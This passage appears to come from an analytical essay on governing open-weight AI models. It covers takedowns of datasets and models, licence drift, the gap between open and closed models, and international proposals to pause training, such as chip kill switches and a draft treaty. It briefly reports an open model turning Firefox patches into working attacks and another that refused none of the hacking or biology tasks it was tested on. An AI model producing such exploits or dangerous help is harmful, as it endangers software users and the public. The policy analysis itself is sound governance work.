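Developers usually publish weights on hosting sites, the largest of which belongs to the New York company Hugging Face. Free software libraries load the weights and run the model, and a licence sets out what users may do with it. Many users then alter the models. They train them further on their own examples (fine-tuning), compress them to run on cheaper machines, or add adapters, which are small files that change what a model produces. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models came from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations.

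Users of a ledger have to agree on one version, because a coin is worth something only where others accept it, but a copy of a model works just as well if everyone else has deleted theirs. In the earlier example of a network split, each user received *k* = 10 times the share of users on the same side, plus *p* = 2 for being on the side they preferred. Users abandon their preferred side once they expect more than 0.5 + *p*/(2*k*) of the others to choose the other one, which is 60% in this example. If being on the same side as others is worth only a tenth as much, so that *k* = 1, the formula gives 150%, and users stay on their preferred side however many others leave it.

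Using the same model as other people still has some value. An adapter usually works only with the model it was made for, and libraries support popular models best. These are reasons to choose a popular version, but they don't let a majority disable the versions other people use.

Splitting off is also easy. Ethereum Classic needed miners and exchange listings, whereas someone who prefers an old model needs only a computer that can store and run it. But that person cannot easily develop it further. Voss points out in *The Model You Cannot Fork* that weights usually come without the training data or training code. He cites an estimate that the cost of the final training run for a leading model has multiplied by about two and a half every year since 2016, reaching around $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. People who reject a developer's decision can keep the model they have, but they will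 probably depend on some developer for the next one.

### Releasing data and models, and withdrawing them

A developer has full control of a model until its release. In Bitcoin, each of several groups could block a change, but a single developer can make a capability public by releasing a model's weights, whatever other developers prefer. Suppose ten developers have equally capable models and each is 90% likely to withhold its weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

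LAION, a German non-profit, learned how hard it is to withdraw a dataset after release. Its LAION-5B dataset listed more than 5.8 billion links to captioned images, and developers used it to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included 1,008 links to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew its datasets the same day under its zero-tolerance policy for illegal content (LAION, 2023). After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European law required the immediate deletion of such data.

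LAION (2024) released a cleaned version eight months later. It had compared its list with about 16 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and addresses, which child protection organisations supplied, and removed 2,236 links. It complained that it had learned of Stanford's findings from a journalist one day before publication.

LAION could not clean other people's copies of its dataset, but it gave them a safer way to do so. Publishing the 2,236 suspected links would have given abusers a directory, so LAION released a new version that left out about 65 million entries, most of them harmless. Holders of the old dataset could delete everything that was missing from the new one. Only about one in 29,000 of the deleted entries was a suspected link, so nobody could pick out the illegal ones. Deleting them was voluntary, however. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds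 AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* had warned that an open dataset is difficult to clean or stop when no central authority hosts the data. After Bitcoin's 2010 repair, by contrast, old nodes switched to the good chain automatically.

The models trained on the old dataset also remained. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel wanted legitimate sites to stop offering an older version of one of them, Stable Diffusion. At the end of August 2024, version 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, where people had downloaded it more than 6 million times in the previous month. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred questions to Runway, the company that had made it. Runway did not answer, but it probably removed the model.

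Civitai, a site for sharing image models, kept the model and said it would remove it only on evidence of misuse. The model also returned to Hugging Face, where the *SD v1.5 community* page lists a volunteer copy, last updated on 7 September 2024, with 2.36 million downloads. If that figure also covers a month, downloads had fallen by about 60%, although some users would have moved to newer models anyway.

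### Hosting sites and GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had faced its first widely discussed case in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had fine-tuned an open language model, GPT-J, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a centre of far-right extremism. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post on the board more than 30,000 times and put it on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

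In the thread *Decision to Post*, a user named KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bot post unfiltered. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the company disliked the experiment but would keep the model, with warnings and without its online demo, because researchers could learn from it. A doctor who worked on safety research suggested having researchers register and describe their projects, as they do when hospitals share patient data. Kilcher asked for a concrete harm that his model made possible and GPT-J did not. Hugging Face then rushed out a feature for restricting access, applied it to GPT-4chan, and eventually blocked the model completely.

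Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, note that Hugging Face had no content policy to apply. Its terms of service let it remove anything "at our sole discretion" if it had a concern. Kilcher had no formal way to appeal, though he could argue his case in public. Users criticised the company both for acting and for waiting, and one of them had already put the weights on the Internet Archive. *GPT4chan Series Release* describes two new models, published on Hugging Face years later, that were trained on 4chan posts, though not on posts from the board Kilcher had used.

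The company adopted its first content policy that August. Since 2023, the policy has taken into account where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Gorwa and Veale distinguish between judging a model by its intended use, its known misuse and its potential use. Potential use is the hardest to judge, because a general-purpose model can do so much.

Hugging Face handled a dispute over the rights to Stable Diffusion 1.5 more carefully. In its *Legal issue(s)* thread, it marked the model's page as disputed, waited for a formal legal request and asked both companies to reply, "if possible publicly". This let both companies respond before anything irreversible had happened, but waiting is better suited to ownership disputes than to cases where a model is hurting someone.

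### Cloud providers and payment firms

Large models need more computing power than most people own, so cloud providers can limit their use by refusing to run them. This check does not last long, because models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the leading models within a year, according to an August 2025 finding listed in *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI.

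In December 2023, the company OctoML was generating images for Civitai's users on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML's executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML introduced a filter that blocked nudity in general, then ended the contract, citing its commitment to responsible AI. Civitai users who thought the filter had made a mistake could only write to OctoML through a contact form. Within days, Civitai said it had found a possible replacement. Anyone could still download models from Civitai and run them at home.

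Payment firms had more influence over Civitai. On 22 May 2025, the day before its card processor stopped handling its payments, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove every model and image of a real person, even harmless ones, as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai did not name the partners. It gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files but did not offer them an appeal.

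Civitai also cited new laws, including the American Take It Down Act, signed that week. But the law firm Skadden's *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025) explains that the act makes sites set up a process for people to have intimate images of themselves removed. The payment firms therefore got a much wider ban than American legislators had required.

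The people in the images had a stronger claim than most of the uploaders. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of 221,304 items on Civitai, about 15%, were adapters made to reproduce a particular real person's likeness. Many were useful mainly for making sexual images without that person's consent. The objection to the ban is that companies that are hard to question chose the rule and gave Civitai about a week to carry it out.

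Users organised an archive and, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the adapters counted earlier. Hugging Face's rules also forbid sexual content made without the subject's consent, but the company has to find such models itself or wait for complaints. New models are easy to make. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80% of Civitai's "Celebrity" models were a kind of adapter that takes little time, computing power or skill to make.

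The pressure also reached Civitai's rival Tensor.Art, which temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July, 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. By October, Civitai (2025) had turned its second site, which allows no sexual content, into a separate platform that takes card payments, while its main site still allowed sexual content. Payment firms could therefore make some material harder to find and less profitable, but they could not stop people who already had the files from using them.

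### Whether licence terms survive

A model's licence is supposed to apply to copies of the model and to models derived from it. Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of 320,065 pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a fine-tuned version of it, and found that the labels differed in 14.98% of the pairs. The changes tended to go from stricter licences to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. When a fine-tuned version no longer had the Gemma label, its new label was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which limits what people may use a model for.

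Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal action. The figures are consistent with this, but uploaders may also have picked a label carelessly. A new label does not cancel the original terms, but some of the changes were presumably allowed, so at most about 48,000 of these models broke their parent's licence by relabelling. This count excludes people who kept the label and ignored the terms.

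Information clearly gets lost when one model is derived from another. A derived model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models carry text indicating that software wrote the description. A user who sees "Apache 2.0" on a great-grandchild of Gemma has little reason to suspect that other terms apply.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) weights models by downloads and finds a different trend, in which licences that allow any use are losing share to licences that list forbidden uses. Both findings can be true, because a few popular models account for a large share of downloads, while Laufer and colleagues count each small derivative as much as a popular model.

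Licences work best against businesses that have something to lose. In July 2025, Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Civitai's image generator would stop offering Stability AI's core models. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Such companies are few and easy to find, unlike people who use a model at home.

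### What governments can reach

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the ban came from an amendment to the AI Act and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Unlike Civitai's uploaders, companies had notice, just over four months from when the amendment entered into force, and can challenge enforcement in court.

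The ban is easiest to enforce against companies that sell or advertise such apps, and harder to enforce against sites that host the models. Gorwa and Veale observed that the draft AI Act would treat these sites as neither developers nor users of the models, although authorities could order takedowns under general product rules. British law may reach further, because its ban on indecent images of children includes data "capable of conversion" into such an image, which could cover some models. Under any of these rules, a private user with an old model is difficult to detect.

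China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

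The exemption is sensible, because no ministry can recall weights that people around the world have downloaded. The draft could still affect the next release. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so making them even slightly harder to publish would matter to users elsewhere.

| Case | Who decided | Under what rule | Appeal | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face | Terms allowing removal at its discretion | Only a public discussion | The weights, on the Internet Archive |
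| LAION-5B, 2023–24 | LAION | Its own policy and data protection law | Not needed for its own dataset | Old copies and models trained on them |
| Civitai's image generator, 2023 | OctoML | Its own commitment to responsible AI | A contact form | Downloads, and other cloud providers |
| Models of real people, 2025 | Civitai, to satisfy payment firms | Conditions for payment services | None offered | Over 5,000 models on Hugging Face |
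| "Nudification" apps, 2026 | EU legislators | The AI Act | Courts | Models already on people's computers |
| China's export controls, 2026 | Commerce ministry | A draft list of technologies | Not yet settled | Everything already public |

### How much time the gap gives

Restricting a capability is most useful before anyone publishes weights that provide it. The time available to do so is roughly how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months.

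The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The estimates overlap, so they don't show whether the gap widened after the summer.

The overall figure may be slightly too small. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions, but only four to six on public ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, on purpose or by accident.

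If a rule takes *L* months to agree and put into effect, and the gap between closed and open-weight models is *G* months, work on the rule has to begin *L* − *G* months before a closed model first has the capability. Bitcoin's SegWit upgrade took about 20 months. At that speed, work on a rule about hacking tools would have to begin more than 13 months before a closed model had the capability, when no one could yet demonstrate the danger. The wait between the EU amendment's entry into force and its ban on nudification apps was just over four months. That wait alone was about as long as the overall gap, and legislators had already needed time to agree on the amendment. People who wait for proof of a danger before starting work on a rule will usually be too late, as they may be with Bitcoin's old signatures.

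The gap is also the time defenders have to repair their software. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost about $1,000 per release.

Holding back a closed model still gives defenders several months if they can use it to find flaws first. The AI Security Institute counts from the closed model's release, so a developer who gives defenders early access adds to their time, but the developer can't choose when the benefit ends. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore goes too far in thinking that open-weight progress has overtaken the debate about access to Mythos, a closed Anthropic model.

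### Who may define "open source"?

For about 25 years, the non-profit Open Source Initiative has decided which software licences count as open source. In October 2024 it published a definition of open-source AI. As Voss summarises it, a developer must provide the weights, the code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for an expert to build a model that works in much the same way. Most models advertised as open do not qualify. Voss argues that even Mistral, which released Large 3 under a permissive licence, does not give users enough to rebuild the model.

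Critics attacked the definition from both sides. The Software Freedom Conservancy and other free-software advocates wanted it to require the training data, because nobody can fully study or reproduce a model without it. Meta, which calls Llama open source, said there was no single definition of open-source AI. The Initiative compromised because developers often have no right to republish the data they trained on. But a developer who could publish the data and prefers not to can also meet the definition.

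The Initiative cannot enforce its decision. It does not own "open source" as a trademark, and the label does not affect how well Llama runs. Its authority rests on legitimacy in Buterin's sense, which comes from continuity and an accepted process. This was usually enough for software, because programmers and corporate buyers checked for an approved licence. But Meta had many users before the definition existed and lost little by ignoring it.

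A label has consequences when someone with power over access or money relies on it. The AI Act exempts some open models from part of the required paperwork, but it applies its own test. Developers must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, but not the training data itself, though every developer of a general-purpose model must still publish a summary of that data. For a company selling in Europe, the Act's test matters more than the Initiative's. Similarly, in 2017, exchanges strongly influenced which coin people called "bitcoin" because they controlled the listings.

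The dispute suggests that expertise and a long record are enough to propose a shared standard but not to make powerful companies follow it. The Initiative's definition would have more influence if hosting sites displayed it beside each model or public buyers required models to meet it. Either step would also give the critics more reason to demand a say in its wording.

### The case for release and the case for restriction

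Open weights let people use AI without depending on a company's goodwill. They can keep their data in their own building, and no developer can withdraw the model or change it overnight. Open models are also cheap, and the newsletter Interconnects describes "incredible cost-reductions" once one can do a given task. Openness also lets outsiders find faults. Stanford's researchers could discover the abuse links in LAION-5B because anyone could inspect the dataset, which is impossible when a company keeps its data secret.

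People who favor restricting open-weight models point out that users can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on tasks involving hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them. Misuse also often harms people who don't use the model. Someone who dislikes a blockchain's override can sell their coins, but a woman can't escape the harm by leaving if someone has trained an adapter on images of her face.

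A good way to decide between these arguments is to ask Kilcher's question of what a release lets people do that they could not do already. GPT-4chan probably added very little, since anyone could have repeated the fine-tuning with GPT-J and the same public dataset. The first open model that can help to make a biological weapon could add a great deal. This favours restricting a few new and dangerous capabilities and leaving the rest open. The gap between closed and open models is also useful here, because tests of closed models show several months ahead what open ones will probably be able to do.

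### Which earlier findings apply

Sui's validators froze coins first and moved them only after a vote, because a freeze was easier to undo. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so a developer can first offer the model through its own service and give researchers access to the weights, then publish them if tests find nothing serious. As with a freeze, the delay should have an end date, or a company could use safety as an excuse never to release anything.

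Published criteria are also worth copying. Hugging Face wrote its rules after blocking GPT-4chan, and later uploaders could at least read them. Payment firms have as much power over a site's income as Tether and Circle have over their dollar tokens, and Civitai's users had even less chance to question how the firms used that power. Giving a written reason and a few weeks' notice would have taken the firms little effort. But notice also gives people time to make copies, so it is better suited to removing harmless portraits than sexual images.

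Child protection organisations maintain lists of known abuse images, which LAION used to clean its data without looking at the pictures. These lists resemble the shared blocklist that network engineers proposed in 2022, but they are already in use. People accept them because almost everyone agrees on what they should contain. A similar list of "dangerous models" would face the same objection as the engineers' proposal, that nobody agrees on who should choose the targets.

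A vote cannot bind the users of an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. If 99% of Llama's users voted to delete it, the other 1% could carry on as before. The rule that best fitted the blockchain cases was that an override succeeds when it takes nothing from a recognised owner and enough participants fear a loss, but that rule assumes participants have to cooperate. For open-weight models, the nearest thing to a collective decision is a hosting site's choice of which models to offer by default. Stable Diffusion 1.5 seems to have lost over half its downloads on Hugging Face although anyone could still get it, so removing a model from a popular site can greatly reduce casual misuse. Removal does little against a determined person, who needs only one copy. Stopping that person would require controlling the chips and training runs before the weights exist.

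## International AI governance: who could stop training, and who would obey

Controlling chips and training runs would take the cooperation of several governments. A government can order companies on its own territory to stop training a model, but it has no such power over companies elsewhere, and it may hesitate to hold back its own while rivals continue. Like miners and node operators, governments can agree on a rule but have no authority above them to enforce it. Proposals for stopping dangerous training differ mostly in who would hold the emergency power.

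### A weekly signature for every chip

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin considers what to do if AI is very dangerous and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may be only a few years away. He would start by making those who build, offer or use AI liable for the harm it causes. If he became convinced that more than liability was needed, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

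Under one proposal, makers of industrial AI hardware would add a secure chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. Ordinary laptops would be exempt. The same signatures would work on every device, so the bodies could not keep one country's hardware running while shutting down another's.

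Buterin wants the system to stop everyone or no one because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Governments tend to exempt their own armed forces and companies that work closely with them from safety rules, and a legal order to shut down leaves room for such exemptions. On Sui, the override was probably easier to accept because its target was narrow. Buterin prefers a very broad target. No one would then have to suspect a rival of getting special treatment, but a hospital's industrial chips would stop along with a weapons laboratory's.

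The chips need all three signatures to keep running, so any one body could stop them by refusing to sign. If each body independently had a 5% chance per year of refusing by mistake or under pressure, the chance of a needless worldwide stop would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14% a year. Requiring only two signatures would reduce this to under 1%, but two bodies would then have to refuse to stop the chips in a real emergency. If each body independently had a 50% chance of refusing in an emergency, the chips would stop 87.5% of the time under Buterin's three-signature rule and 50% of the time under the two-signature rule.

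A refusal would take effect within a week, and nobody would have to ratify it. The mechanism wouldn't enforce the intended limit of one or two years, since the chips would stay off until all three bodies signed again. The bodies might also never refuse to sign. Buterin has in mind a refusal when there are warning signs that AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophic damage, but somebody would have to judge when that point had come. ICANN refused to remove Russia's domains partly because its policies gave it no mandate to do so, and a body that had signed every week for years could make a similar excuse.

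The scheme would also take years to become effective, because it covers only new chips. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and every new chip has the check. Older chips would provide more than 10% of the total for about 3.3 years, and more than 1% for about 6.6. Buterin calls the pause a temporary stopgap, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. In December 2025 he argued that building the capability to pause would be more useful than slowing down immediately, but the scheme is still only a proposal.

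### A treaty with inspectors

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide ban on the largest training runs, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group whose researchers doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence before they build it. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations a training run may use. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

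| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Over 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |

The ban would start below the amount of computation developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The last rule in the table covers open-weight models released before the treaty. The drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but think governments could prevent anyone from making major improvements to them.

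Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach the amount of computation at which monitoring begins and about two years to reach the amount that is banned, so anyone trying to evade the ban would have to hide a much larger group.

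An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body below it could pause a training run that showed worrying results. In an emergency, the body's director could also tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This emergency power resembles the freezes on Sui and Gnosis Chain, except that those had no expiry date.

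A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, but only after the Council had agreed by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of its council. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own satellites and intelligence services. The draft also promises asylum to people who report violations.

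The draft treaty requires the least agreement for its strongest and least reversible power. Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment without waiting for a vote. On Sui, the irreversible step had to wait for one. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues argue that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, and that stating the conditions openly makes the threat clearer and harder to abuse. That is a fair reason to write the rule down, but it does little to reassure a country that might be attacked because of mistaken intelligence.

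The draft would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, though its drafters say they dislike restricting research. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three every year, or 81 over four years. To keep the same degree of control after four years, inspectors would have to monitor anything more powerful than a fifth of one H100, including some gaming computers. Inspectors would also interview researchers, around 5,000 of whom work at the top AI companies by the drafters' estimate.

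Under other treaty proposals, governments would change the limits to try to keep up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes that Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to do this. If the estimate is right, a limit could be three times too high by the next meeting.

The halt could last decades. It would end when members judged that researchers could reliably control superintelligence and that other dangers, such as misuse, were contained. A country outside the treaty could not get AI chips or chip-making machines from members and might be attacked if it resumed training. When Scher and colleagues published the draft, they wrote that the political will for it did not exist, and no government has adopted it since.

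### Advice from the United Nations

The UN has two AI bodies, and neither can order anyone to stop training. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva five days later. It brought together governments, companies, academics and campaigners for two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The UN limited both bodies to non-military AI, so they don't cover military users, whom Buterin worries about most.

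The UN's scientific panel on AI warned that by the time the evidence about a danger is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Bitcoin's developers face the same difficulty with quantum computers, but they could use a tripwire, because a forged signature is proof that any node can check. No comparable test exists for AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, but governments that agree with him can still disagree about when to stop training.

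Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs to understand political realities to be useful to governments, but also needs freedom from political influence to be credible. Governments now have only a moderate reason to interfere, because the panel's findings aren't binding. If a finding could trigger a shutdown of the world's chips, every large AI power would want its own people on the panel. A panel used this way would therefore need much stronger protection from political influence than an advisory body does.

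The panel and the Dialogue are still at an early stage. In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged the Dialogue's new chairs to build the next meeting around the panel's work. A government that stopped attending would lose little beyond the chance to influence the others.

### Promises by American companies

Unlike states, companies have an authority above them. So far the American government has asked the leading AI developers for promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety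 Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but will face no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

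For now, a company that leaves the accord loses only some goodwill. The auditors may find problems that staff have missed, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. The company still decides whether to stop a training run after a bad report.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model without waiting for an auditor. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement, which said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six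 weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a delay that takes away a good part of one company's lead may hardly slow the field.

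A waiting period for every new model would do more. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next. If it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, according to the forecasting model. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation by about two months in the same model. Both estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

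Other miners followed BTC Guild's costly switch in 2013 because they all wanted to end up on the same chain, but Anthropic's rivals have no such reason to wait for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies instead on a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good safety practices because job candidates and customers ask for them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company racing to stay in front so that others copy its safety practices also gives them a reason to race.

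| | Who can stop training, and on what evidence | How fast, and who ratifies it | How it ends | If one party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's chips | Any one of three bodies, on warning signs it finds serious | Within a week; nobody | All three bodies sign again | If a body leaves, every chip stops; a state could build chips without the check |
| Draft treaty | The technical body, on monitoring; any member, by force, on credible evidence | At once; the Council must approve new limits within 30 days and reviews attacks afterwards | Members judge that superintelligence can be safe | It loses access to chips and may face attack |
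| UN panel and Dialogue | Nobody; they publish evidence and discuss it | Does not apply | Does not apply | The others keep meeting |
| White House accord | Each company, on its own checks and its auditor's | Whenever the company chooses; nobody outside it | The company decides | No penalty |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic, on its own standards | At once; nobody outside it | In January at the earliest | Anthropic can resume when it likes |

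### Why leaving a pause may pay

Leaving a blockchain usually costs the person who leaves, but a country that leaves an AI pause may gain, because it can get ahead while the others wait. Suppose that training alone gives a country an advantage worth 5 and costs its rival 5, and that each country that trains also adds an expected loss of 3 to both, from accidents and misuse. The gains to one country are then:

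| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −8 |
| It trains | 2 | −6 |

The country gains 2 more by training, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both train and end up at −6, although both would have preferred 0. A joint pause is therefore unstable, unlike a network on which everyone has chosen the same side. Getting both countries to expect a pause is not enough to sustain it, even if they agree that it is the best shared outcome.

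If the expected loss from training were 6 instead of 3, it would exceed the advantage of 5, and each country would do better to pause even if the other did not. Much of the disagreement about a treaty is therefore about how dangerous AI is, and better evidence on that could help more than a better-designed treaty. Penalties could also make pausing the better choice. If a country caught cheating lost 10, cheating would leave it worse off on average than pausing once the chance of getting caught exceeded 20%.

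The temptation to leave an agreement is strong because the leading countries are close together in AI development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months and considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research now because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate, and resume research only if negotiations failed. He gives the institute's draft as one example of a deal worth seeking.

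The US and Chinese governments have taken a small step toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomes the White House's moves in September to set it up. Although a hotline cannot stop a training run, it could help prevent a misunderstanding.

### What others can see

Nobody can secretly break a blockchain's rules, because every node checks every block, but a training run leaves no public record. A cheat with 1,000 hidden H100s, worth about $31 million at the price given earlier, could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks if the chips ran at half their full speed. The chips and their cooling would draw perhaps 1.5 megawatts, which could plausibly be passed off as a factory's power use. A run a thousand times larger would take the same chips more than 60 years, so inspectors could spot the largest projects much more easily than those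 just over the limit.

States also have courts and armies. A court can order a company to stop training and have its machines seized, whereas no court could move the bitcoin stolen from Binance without the thief's key. So a pause is easier to enforce inside a country than an override is on Bitcoin. Between countries, the threat of force may deter cheating, but it also makes a false alarm far more dangerous. By comparison, Ethereum's users in 2016 risked at worst a split and a fall in the price of their coins.

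### Chips as a chokepoint

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Most are made in Taiwan, chiefly by TSMC, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that cooperate with these suppliers can find out where new chips go and block sales to a country that breaks an agreement.

This is a weaker power than Tether and Circle have. They can freeze dollar tokens that other people hold, but a chip that has already been sold works whether or not its maker approves. Buterin's weekly signature would make it possible to disable chips after sale, roughly as dollar tokens can already be frozen, but it could not single anyone out.

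People would also try to avoid it, as the Binance thief did by selling dollar tokens at a loss. A government that expected a pause would have reason to stockpile old chips, or to fund an industry that makes chips without the check, even if those chips were worse and more expensive. The treaty's drafters want to act early partly because every year of waiting puts more chips in more places.

A chokepoint can also serve the country that controls it. Mowshowitz lists three chip bills that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They are mainly part of the American effort to keep advanced chips from China. Buterin criticises export controls for assuming that one side is trustworthy and the other is not. If China saw inspections and chip checks as a way to preserve an American lead, it would have little reason to accept them. But a country that dropped its export controls before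 reaching an agreement would lose something it could bargain with.

### One authority or several

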